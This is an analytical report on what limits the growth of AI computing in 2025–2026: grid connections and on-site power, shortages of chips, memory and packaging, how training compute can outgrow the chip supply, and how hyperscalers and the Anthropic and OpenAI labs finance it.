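Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they have filed since 2000 to connect power plants to the grid. Nobody knows whether data center developers in Texas will withdraw at the same rate, but if they did, 40 GW would remain, still almost half the state's record demand. Lovins (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that the utility serving Northern Virginia has contracts for 40 GW of new data centers, about eight times its present data center load.

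Grid operators have tried to discourage speculative applications by raising deposits and requiring developers to disclose duplicate requests and show that they have land. Many now study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal disrupts fewer of the others. The backlog has still grown despite these changes. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast lane, reasoning that developers who expect to build will bid more than those who don't. AI companies would probably do well in such auctions, since electricity is a small part of their costs.

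### Generating power on site

A developer that doesn't want to wait for a grid connection can generate its own power on site. When xAI opened its data center in Memphis in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid. The company installed 422 MW of gas turbines and planned to keep them as emergency backup once the grid connection was ready.

A data center that runs on on-site gas without a grid connection needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns, maintenance and changes in load. The IEA calculates that a reliable on-site supply takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand. A 1 GW site would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines, some of which would usually stand idle.

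Gas turbines are scarce as well. Orders rose 70% in 2025. CSIS wrote that year that a gas plant can take as little as a year to build, but that a developer ordering equipment then was unlikely to have a plant running before 2030. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) points to a faster option, smaller turbines derived from jet engines, which can take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for a large, efficient plant. Some have cost over 50% more. According to Tom's Hardware, so many developers now want the smaller turbines that they are running short too, partly for lack of blades.

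The IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster route for the industry as a whole. It expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the American projects it tracks by satellite have begun clearing land or building. Epoch AI reports an estimate that a large off-grid site running on solar panels, with some gas as backup, would take about two years to build. However, 2 GW of panels would cover an area the size of Manhattan, and Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale site that relied mainly on solar. CSIS expects new types of nuclear reactor to contribute significantly only by the mid-2030s.

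### Connections that the grid can interrupt

Utilities size the grid for a peak in demand that lasts a few hours a year. In Texas, 42% of the grid's capacity went unused for half of 2024. A data center that agrees to cut its demand during the peak can use the idle capacity the rest of the time, and the utility can connect it before finishing grid upgrades. Engineers call this a flexible or non-firm connection.

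The existing US grid could take about 76 GW of data centers if they used 0.25% less electricity over the year, according to a study that Epoch AI cites. That reduction equals 22 hours of complete shutdown, but the study assumed partial cuts spread over 85 hours. A 1% reduction would make room for 126 GW. Epoch AI thinks these figures may be too optimistic, since nobody has tried flexible demand on anything like that scale.

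An operator can cut its demand on the grid by slowing down its computing or switching to its own generators or batteries. Pausing a training run is easier than pausing a service that customers are using. Many sites will have batteries anyway to smooth out swings in demand from AI computing, which can exceed half a site's rated capacity within a second. The IEA expects data centers to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030.

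The rules are starting to allow such arrangements. FERC has told PJM to offer three new kinds of service to data centers that share a site with a power plant and are willing to limit what they draw from the grid (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load*, 2026). Google has agreed to make its electricity demand flexible in Indiana and Tennessee. Compulsory cuts are much less popular. Technology companies opposed a PJM proposal that would have imposed them if too few data centers volunteered. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation, because it found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026).

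Rob Gramlich, who runs the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Fortune (2026) that some data centers may have to either wait years for full service or accept a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

### Opposition from neighbors

Even where power is available, developers may not get permission to build. *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026) reports that American voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on November 3, 2026. Such measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organized, so the results overstate national opposition. But a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer also found that 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area.

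Electricity bills are one of the main complaints about data centers, and the evidence that data centers raise them is mixed. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6% to 10% to the bill if utilities passed it on in full. The IEA looked more broadly and has so far found no clear relationship between data center growth and electricity prices. Both findings can be true because a new customer can lower everyone else's bills if it uses spare capacity and pays its share of the grid's fixed costs, but can raise them if the utility has to build new infrastructure to serve it.

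Who pays for the infrastructure is a political choice. Data centers paid $3.12 billion (38%) of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025 across the four grids that Feng and You studied. They could afford to pay the rest, and making them do so would remove one reason for the opposition.

### Why delay costs more than electricity

Amazon runs a data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at about 1.1 GW and its capital cost at $35 billion. At full power all year, it would use about 9.6 TWh (1.1 GW × 8,760 hours). The table is based on an electricity price of $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and writing off the whole cost of the site over five years.

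| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site and equipment, per year | $35 billion ÷ 5 | $7 billion |
| Electricity, per year | 9.6 million MWh × $60 | $0.6 billion |
| Electricity at triple the price, per year | 9.6 million MWh × $180 | $1.7 billion |
| One month with the finished site idle | $7 billion ÷ 12 | $0.6 billion |

Electricity is about 8% of the total yearly cost, and tripling its price would raise that total by only 15%. These figures are rough because they assume a five-year write-off and constant full power, while buildings last longer and few sites run at full power all the time. Even with a ten-year write-off, electricity would be only about 14% of the total.

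A month of delay costs about as much as a year of electricity. If paying double for power for a whole year let a developer with a finished site open a month sooner, it would still break even. A developer whose chips have not arrived loses less by waiting, though it still gives up the revenue. This explains why xAI rented generators that cost far more to run than a large power plant, and why CSIS found that developers care more about getting power soon than about its price. Faster connections could greatly speed up AI's growth, but cheaper electricity would have little effect.

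### Is power the tightest limit?

CSIS called electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing in 2025. It reported that the largest cloud companies could not get enough power to run the chips they already had. According to the newsletter writer ruima, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also said the company is short of power rather than chips, and that chips sit idle without a building ready to run them.

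Epoch AI disagreed in December 2025, arguing that power would add months rather than years to building times. It compared a high estimate of demand, 100 GW for American AI by 2030, with the possible supply. Two of the three largest turbine makers planned to produce more than 200 GW of gas turbines by 2030, though for customers worldwide. Solar power might reliably support another 40 GW of data centers, and flexible demand 76 GW or more. Epoch AI also argued that America still knew how to build power plants but had had little reason to, because electricity use had been flat for decades and real prices had barely moved. Because chips cost roughly ten times as much as power at leading sites, companies that can afford the chips can outbid almost anyone for electricity.

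CSIS and Epoch AI disagree less about the grid than they seem to. CSIS found effectively no spare capacity at the peak, while Epoch AI found plenty during the rest of the year. Who is right depends largely on whether data centers will accept interruptions to their power and whether regulators will let utilities offer service on those terms. It also depends on the supply of turbines. CSIS treated the backlog as fixed for several years, while Epoch AI expected manufacturers to expand and AI companies to buy places in the queue from other customers.

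The evidence since then supports Epoch AI's view that growth can continue, but is less clear on how long the delays will be. The IEA tracks 93 large AI data centers by satellite, and their estimated capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in the two years to September 2026. Power shortages did not stop that growth, though they may have slowed it. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data center projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules developers are counting on. In November the IEA listed shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment among the limits on growth. The wait for power seems to delay companies by months if they can pay for a way around the queue, and by years if they need a full grid connection in a crowded region.

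That month Howden, an insurance broker with a commercial interest in such risks, published a comparison that made the problem look much worse. Howden reported that since 2000 the power going to American data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year, and the capacity of the grid by 2%. But data centers took only about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025, so growth of 19% would add demand equal to about 1% of the grid's capacity, half of what the grid adds in a year at Howden's rate. If both rates continued, data centers would take about 11% of capacity by 2030.

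Howden also calculated that to keep their share at 5%, data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power, or roughly 110 GW, from off-grid sources by 2030. The firm thinks this is unlikely. That much off-grid power would imply about 190 GW of data centers in the United States alone, while the IEA expects about 240 GW worldwide.

Amory Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, worries that companies will build too many power plants. In 1999 the US coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the nation's electricity by 2020, but data centers used only 1.9% of it in 2018. Officials had believed the claim, and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed, at great cost to investors. Lovins thinks this could happen again, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, because AI is quickly becoming more efficient and developers have proposed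 many data centers that they will never build.

The history is a good reason to distrust the queues and the highest forecasts. It is weaker evidence against the IEA's projection, which allows for some projects never being built and starts from electricity use that has already risen sharply. A shortage now could also be followed by a glut, because plants that utilities order during the shortage will open years later, when demand may have changed. Lovins therefore wants regulators to make data center developers guarantee their payments for power with bonds or insurance, so that households don't pay for plants built for customers who never arrive.

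China has much less trouble building power plants. It connected 429 GW of new capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted in the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83% of the increase, so the gap in what the new plants can supply at peak demand is smaller than the gap in capacity. Still, the IEA expects China's electricity use to grow by about 2,600 TWh by 2030, more than five times the growth it projects for all the world's data centers. Chinese AI companies are instead short of efficient chips, so they need more electricity for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI argues that even with unlimited power, China would need more and better chips to overtake the United States in computing.

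## Chips, memory and construction time

Power was the most common limit on new computing capacity in 2024 and 2025, but chip production took its place in 2026, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. One sign of the shortage was that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than several years earlier, even though newer chips do the same work for less money. Microsoft was still mainly worried about power in late 2025, but OpenAI executives said early in 2026 that their shortage had moved from power to chips.

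### From silicon to server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Its fabrication plants, or fabs, print the circuits that do the arithmetic onto silicon discs called wafers. TSMC then cuts each wafer into pieces called logic dies. The most complex machines in a fab come from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

An AI chip also needs memory to hold the model while it runs. This high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the most expensive part of the chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers, so that data can move faster. TSMC then mounts the logic dies and the HBM on one base, a step called advanced packaging. Manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, which account for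 about 60% of the cost of an AI data center, according to Deloitte.

All this takes months on existing production lines. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. In May 2025, CoreWeave, which rents out computing, took about three months to install new hardware, but by the end of that year it took weeks.

Adding capacity takes much longer. A memory fab takes three to five years, according to TechInsights' *Why the AI Memory Shortage Could Keep DRAM and NAND Prices High*. The other figures below come from CNAS and Epoch AI.

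| Stage | Main suppliers | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC | About 2 years to re-equip a fab, 2 to 5 years to build one |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 3 to 5 years from groundbreaking to substantial output |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Capacity grew about fivefold in the two years to the end of 2025 |
| Server installation | Cloud companies | Weeks to three months |
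| Buildings | Cloud companies and AI developers | 1 to 2 years, and under 2 for the largest sites |

In 2025 the four big chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, so packaging and memory limited AI chip output. By 2026 wafers were scarce too. The newest AI chips need TSMC's 3-nanometer production lines, which ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and were roughly full by the end of the year. TSMC also reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, in case demand for AI disappears. Packaging had become easier to get, though a packaging shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million.

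### Why memory ran short

Memory makers were losing money in 2023 and 2024, so they cut their investment in new fabs. Since a fab takes three to five years to build, plants they might have started then would be opening between 2026 and 2029.

Meanwhile, AI came to need far more memory. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so a factory that switches to HBM produces much less memory in total. Each generation of AI chips also carries more HBM than the last. Manufacturers used to increase output by fitting more memory onto each wafer, but that progress has stalled over the past decade.

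CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* cites a projection that data centers would take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. OpenAI alone reportedly signed agreements in 2025 for up to 40% of global DRAM production. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% that year, and analysts expected higher memory prices to shrink the personal computer market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026.

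The manufacturers expect the shortage to last. Samsung has sold its entire 2027 output of HBM4, its current generation of HBM, and expects the shortage to worsen that year and supply to remain limited in 2028, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Samsung blames the next generations of HBM, which need larger dies and more metal layers. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). One of its new plants, costing $13 billion, will not start until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

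Both companies profit from the shortage, and some observers think they are prolonging it. IDC (2026), a market research firm, says manufacturers are managing supply, letting prices rise instead of expanding quickly. SK Hynix's accounts give this view some support. Its revenue more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and operating profit reached 80% of revenue, but it planned to raise investment in capacity by only about a third. It has reason to be cautious, because earlier booms ended in gluts that bankrupted most of the industry. Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reported in July that investors were already worried about another glut.

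Long-term contracts are better evidence of demand than the manufacturers' forecasts. They cover over half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028, and 60% to 70% of Samsung's. But contracts can also overstate demand. During the pandemic shortage, customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting them. Shortages look likely through 2027 whatever happens to demand, because the new fabs will not reach volume production until late 2027 or 2028 (Fortune, 2026). The forecast for 2030 depends on AI spending continuing to rise.

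### How fast capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 first sold in large numbers. Its older estimate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 is higher because it measures the total stock of chips and includes the 2023 surge.

The current growth rate is roughly consistent with spending. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital expenditure by about 70% a year, and a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year. Together these give growth of about 2.2 times a year.

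Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the data end before Nvidia recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips. More recently, Epoch AI found that shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is a tenth of all the AI computing power sold worldwide up to the end of 2025. The doubling is only weak evidence against a slowdown, because it covers one quarter and one chip designer.

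Construction time has not slowed this growth much. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by SpaceX, which now also owns xAI. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the site would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, and SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million.

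### The argument from longer lead times

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in computing would soon slow because each expansion takes longer to build than the last. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about six months. A data center costing $3 billion takes one to two years, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. At about $300 billion, a developer would need so many chips that manufacturers would have to build new fabs, which takes four to five years. On average, every tenfold increase in investment adds about a year.

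The delay matters because nobody knows how much a larger investment will earn. Investors therefore prefer to expand in steps, waiting for products to reach customers before deciding on the next step. An investor who refuses to wait must commit the larger sum before the previous one has shown any return. If each step multiplies investment by ten and takes two years, investment grows about 3.2 times a year. Growth falls to 2.2 times a year if each step takes three years, and to 1.8 times if it takes four. When OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, Epoch AI calculated that the existing trend would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and that longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

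Epoch AI also gave reasons it might be wrong. Better tests of AI's economic value could show investors the likely returns before a product goes on sale. Developers could also build faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days.

So far, spending by the leading developers has sped up. The argument started from growth of 2.2 times a year at OpenAI, but the company planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the year before. Anthropic's spending is growing about 4 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Some construction schedules have also shortened. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to be ready in late 2029 or 2030. In its 2026 data, the site was planned to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, though Epoch AI did not expect any of the site's computing to be running by December 2026.

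Investors have also received evidence sooner than the argument implied. Operators open large sites in phases, so customers can use the first buildings while workers finish the rest. Amazon's site in Indiana had 300,000 H100-equivalents running in June 2025 and 690,000 nine months later. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in one quarter, so investors could see the demand long before the next site was finished.

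The argument fits chipmakers better than AI developers. TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the success of ChatGPT. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is nervous about whether AI demand is real, and that careless expansion would be a disaster for the company. That caution partly caused the 2026 shortage. The longest delays in the argument begin at about $300 billion, six times OpenAI's planned spending for 2026, so that part of the argument has not yet been tested.

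### How training can outgrow the chip supply

Training compute has grown about 5 times a year, twice as fast as chip sales. This is possible because one training run uses only a small part of the world's computing:

compute of a run = world capacity × developer's share × share of its capacity used for the run × length of the run

If world capacity grows 2.5 times a year and the compute of the largest run grows 5 times, the product of the other three factors must double every year. Training runs are already approaching nine months, and developers have little more to gain from lengthening them, so most of that increase must come from the two shares.

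The leading developers' share of the world's computing has grown quickly. OpenAI's capacity rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | Computing used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
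| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running at the time. The rest served other companies' models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and AI for images, biology and robotics. Leading developers can take over more of this capacity if they outbid its current users.

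A developer can also devote more of its own computing to training. OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference, and in 2024 most of its R&D computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. But R&D's share fell from 2024 to 2025 as serving customers took up more of the total.

Neither a developer's share of the world's computing nor the share of its own computing that it puts into one training run can exceed 100%. OpenAI had about 11% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. Suppose its largest training run used a tenth of that, or 1.1% of the world total. If the run's share of the world total doubled every year, it would pass 17% after four years and 70% after six, and in the seventh year the run would need more computing than exists. The practical limit would come sooner. If a developer had 40% of the world's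 computing and put half of it into one run, that run would use 20% of the total, and at this rate OpenAI's largest run would reach that level in just over four years.

The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, faster than the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly sales. If the stock kept tripling each year, the same limit would be almost six years away. In 2025, Epoch AI expected developers to sustain fivefold growth for only one or two more years by moving computing into training.

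### Why capacity for agents grew faster

Estimates in H100-equivalents compare chips' peak arithmetic speed, but running an agent also depends heavily on memory. For each token an agent writes, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far. This record grows very long during a long task. SemiAnalysis explains that such records can fill the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so operators have to move part of them to slower memory.

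Suppose a chip can do the arithmetic for 1,000 tokens a second, but its memory can supply the data for only 300. The chip will produce 300 tokens a second, and only faster memory would raise that number.

Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in 8-bit arithmetic, a common format for running models, grew 2.6-fold, probably because newer chips have improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic. CNAS reports that the total bandwidth of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the rate at which it can move data, has been growing more than fourfold a year, close to the growth in agent capacity.

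Estimates of chip supply in H100-equivalents have therefore understated how quickly companies can expand their agent services. They are more accurate for pre-training, which depends more on arithmetic. Their accuracy for reinforcement learning is in between, because the model spends much of that training writing out attempts. The memory shortage also threatens agent services more than these estimates suggest, since a chip with too little memory can't use all its arithmetic speed.

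Even growth of 4.6 times a year may not end the shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Agents also need ordinary processors to run browsers and other software, and CNAS expects those to run short.

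## Money: whether revenue can pay for the computing

Companies are buying AI chips as fast as manufacturers can make them, but revenue from AI users does not yet pay for most of those chips. Much of the money comes from older businesses such as advertising and online retail, and a growing share comes from lenders and shareholders who expect AI revenue to keep rising. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. The largest cloud companies will spend over four times that on data centers and equipment this year.

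### The revenue loop

A developer releases a better model, and people and firms pay to use it. The revenue covers part of the cost of more computing, and investors and lenders cover the rest because the revenue is growing. The developer uses the new computing to run experiments, train a successor and serve more customers. If the successor is better, it brings in more revenue. This cycle has been called the compute feedback loop (You and Bye).

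AI companies can fund a lot of computing on the expectation of future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

The loop can fail at any step. A new model may not attract customers, or competition may force its developer to cut prices. Investors may lose patience. In October 2026, CoreWeave's bond yields were rising and the cost of insuring Meta's debt was at a record high, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026). The developer may also be unable to get computing on time, or the computing may produce a smaller improvement than the last round did. All of these risks are worse because a developer signs contracts for computing years ahead, while its customers can cancel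 a subscription within a month.

### Spending by the largest cloud companies

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital expenditure by hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers, at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. The consensus forecast for 2027 is about $1.1 trillion.

Other totals differ because analysts count different companies and different kinds of spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. He thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. The research firm TrendForce, which also counts Oracle and four Chinese companies, expects $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

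Spending was still accelerating in the autumn. Fitzgerald's four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Only Microsoft lowered its spending plan for the year, by $5 billion, and it blamed other firms for delivering capacity late. Some of the increase went to higher memory prices rather than extra computing.

The analysts' consensus in Vanguard's chart is that spending will level off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. If that happened, and a dollar kept buying about 30% more computing each year, the total computing power of new chips would grow by about 30% a year instead of 2.5-fold. But analysts' forecasts have been far too low before. Their consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

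### From cash to debt

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for nearly all of this from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Epoch AI found that the combined operating cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle had grown about 23% a year since 2023, while their capital expenditure had grown about 70% a year. On those trends, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

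That forecast was about right for the group. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they brought in. Under Epoch AI's trend, Alphabet and Meta would not have done so until 2027. Over twelve months, the free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure) of the four companies in Fitzgerald's analysis fell from $209 billion to $62 billion.

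The companies still report large profits because their accounts spread the cost of a data center over its life. But they now need outside financing. FactSet (2026) calculates that the five companies' added debt equaled 9% of their capital expenditure in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Alphabet also raised $84.75 billion by selling shares, a record for a listed company. The five had signed about $820 billion of leases that did not yet appear as liabilities on their balance sheets.

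Most of the five companies can afford to borrow more. Four owe about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less. Oracle owes much more, partly because it has contracted to build capacity for OpenAI. In July the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to the lowest investment grade.

Shareholders have become less patient. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion of market value in one day after their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). In that quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion, and revenue at Amazon's cloud business rose 39% to $46 billion. Even with that growth, investors could doubt that demand would repay the spending soon enough.

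In its Financial Stability Report of November 26, 2026, the Bank of England called AI's financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was now more likely to spread to others. The hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt that year, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

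Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' financial exposure to AI at more than $4 trillion, much of it in debt and commitments off their balance sheets. Those arrangements could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations for AI revenue. Trouble at one firm can also raise the cost of borrowing for similar projects elsewhere. Some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, have already become choosier about data centers.

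### Suppliers that finance their customers

The Bank used "circular" to describe deals in which a supplier provides money to its own customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a data center company, which spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker records $1 billion of sales, and the data center company records growth. But nobody outside the two firms has paid for anything yet, and if no one ever does, the chipmaker will have given its chips away.

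Nvidia is the main example. Liu and Mishra report in *Who’s paying whom?* that it is investing $30 billion in OpenAI and guaranteeing up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio. The Straits Times reports in *Nvidia’s web of AI bets* that it has also promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity from CoreWeave if no other customer wants it.

The main objection is that such deals make real demand hard to measure. Foroohar, in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*, compares Nvidia with Cisco, which lent internet companies the money to buy its network equipment before the crash of 2000 and 2001. When those customers could not repay, Cisco cut back its lending, and its orders fell further. Foroohar puts Nvidia's vendor financing at just under $700 billion, compared with $1.3 billion of lease debt at Cisco in 2001. The Nvidia total depends heavily on what counts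 as financing. The Straits Times and Liu and Mishra give figures for Nvidia stakes and guarantees that add up to less than $200 billion, and Nvidia may never have to pay out on the guarantees.

Defenders of vendor financing say suppliers are filling a real gap in funding. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that AI developers are the first start-ups to need tens of billions of dollars to get started, far more than ordinary investors usually provide. Michael Cusumano of MIT thinks Nvidia has few better uses for its profits, since running its own data centers would mean competing with its biggest customers. Foroohar herself grants that vendor financing rarely causes a full financial crisis. American railroads, for example, once lent farmers money to buy land along their lines. Some of the farmers failed, but the railroads greatly raised the value of farmland over the following decades.

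Epoch AI follows one purchase for Anthropic to make the most detailed case that revenue can pay for the computing. A company set up for the deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors can recover money from the equipment, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, covers most of the remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom backs, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not back, which is repaid last.

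Much of this financing came together before Anthropic's revenue took off in 2026. Epoch AI therefore concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to limit leading developers in the near term. The $4.5 billion of debt without a guarantee is good evidence that outsiders will take a risk on Anthropic directly. But Broadcom guaranteed 87% of the debt, and a supplier's guarantee is worth least when all AI demand falls, because the supplier's own sales fall too. Lenders were also less cautious early in the year than in November.

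How worrying a circular deal is depends on who ultimately pays. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson considers an Nvidia sale to CoreWeave, funded with Nvidia's own money, weaker evidence of demand than a sale to Microsoft when Microsoft is serving OpenAI and OpenAI is serving a paying business. The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore unusually important, because both companies sell to the final customers.

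### Two labs in the third quarter

Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion on computing and other infrastructure, and OpenAI about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Their combined commitments nearly equal the $1.7 trillion of signed but undelivered orders at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, although some of the labs' contracts are with other suppliers. The cloud companies' plans therefore depend heavily on two customers, whose finances differ sharply.

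| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Adjusted operating result, leaving out some costs | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Operating result with those costs included | Loss of $0.57 billion | Loss of about $13.5 billion |

News reports put OpenAI's loss at either $10.9 billion (Jin, *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*) or $13.5 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Life.ru's *Заработали $10 млрд, потеряли почти $11 млрд* explains that the lower figure leaves out $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its employees in shares. Paying in shares uses no cash, but it leaves existing shareholders owning less of the company.

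Anthropic's adjusted profit is calculated from the 15% margin reported in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), and it leaves out about $3 billion of costs. If the two companies make similar adjustments, OpenAI did about $13 billion worse than Anthropic on either measure. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, but that figure is a poor measure of its business. In the first nine months of 2026, $94 billion of its $104 billion net loss was an accounting charge on financing agreements, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Some of these agreements are notes that investors can exchange for shares, which count as a bigger liability when the company becomes more valuable.

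OpenAI's revenue rose by about $3.3 billion from the second quarter, but its adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion, so its loss grew. Its loss per dollar of sales fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare because the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and then pays the cloud company a fee. OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reports that OpenAI first told investors its annualized revenue for September was approaching $70 billion, then gave a figure of almost $50 billion. The higher figure came mainly from an attempt to count sales the way Anthropic does.

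Reuters put the fees Anthropic pays its cloud partners at about 16% of the sales made through them, and those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025. If they still make up half, subtracting the fees lowers Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by 8%, to $15.6 billion. The gap in customers' spending on the two companies' models is therefore smaller than the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion. But a company can pay for computing only with the money it keeps, and Anthropic is still well ahead on that measure.

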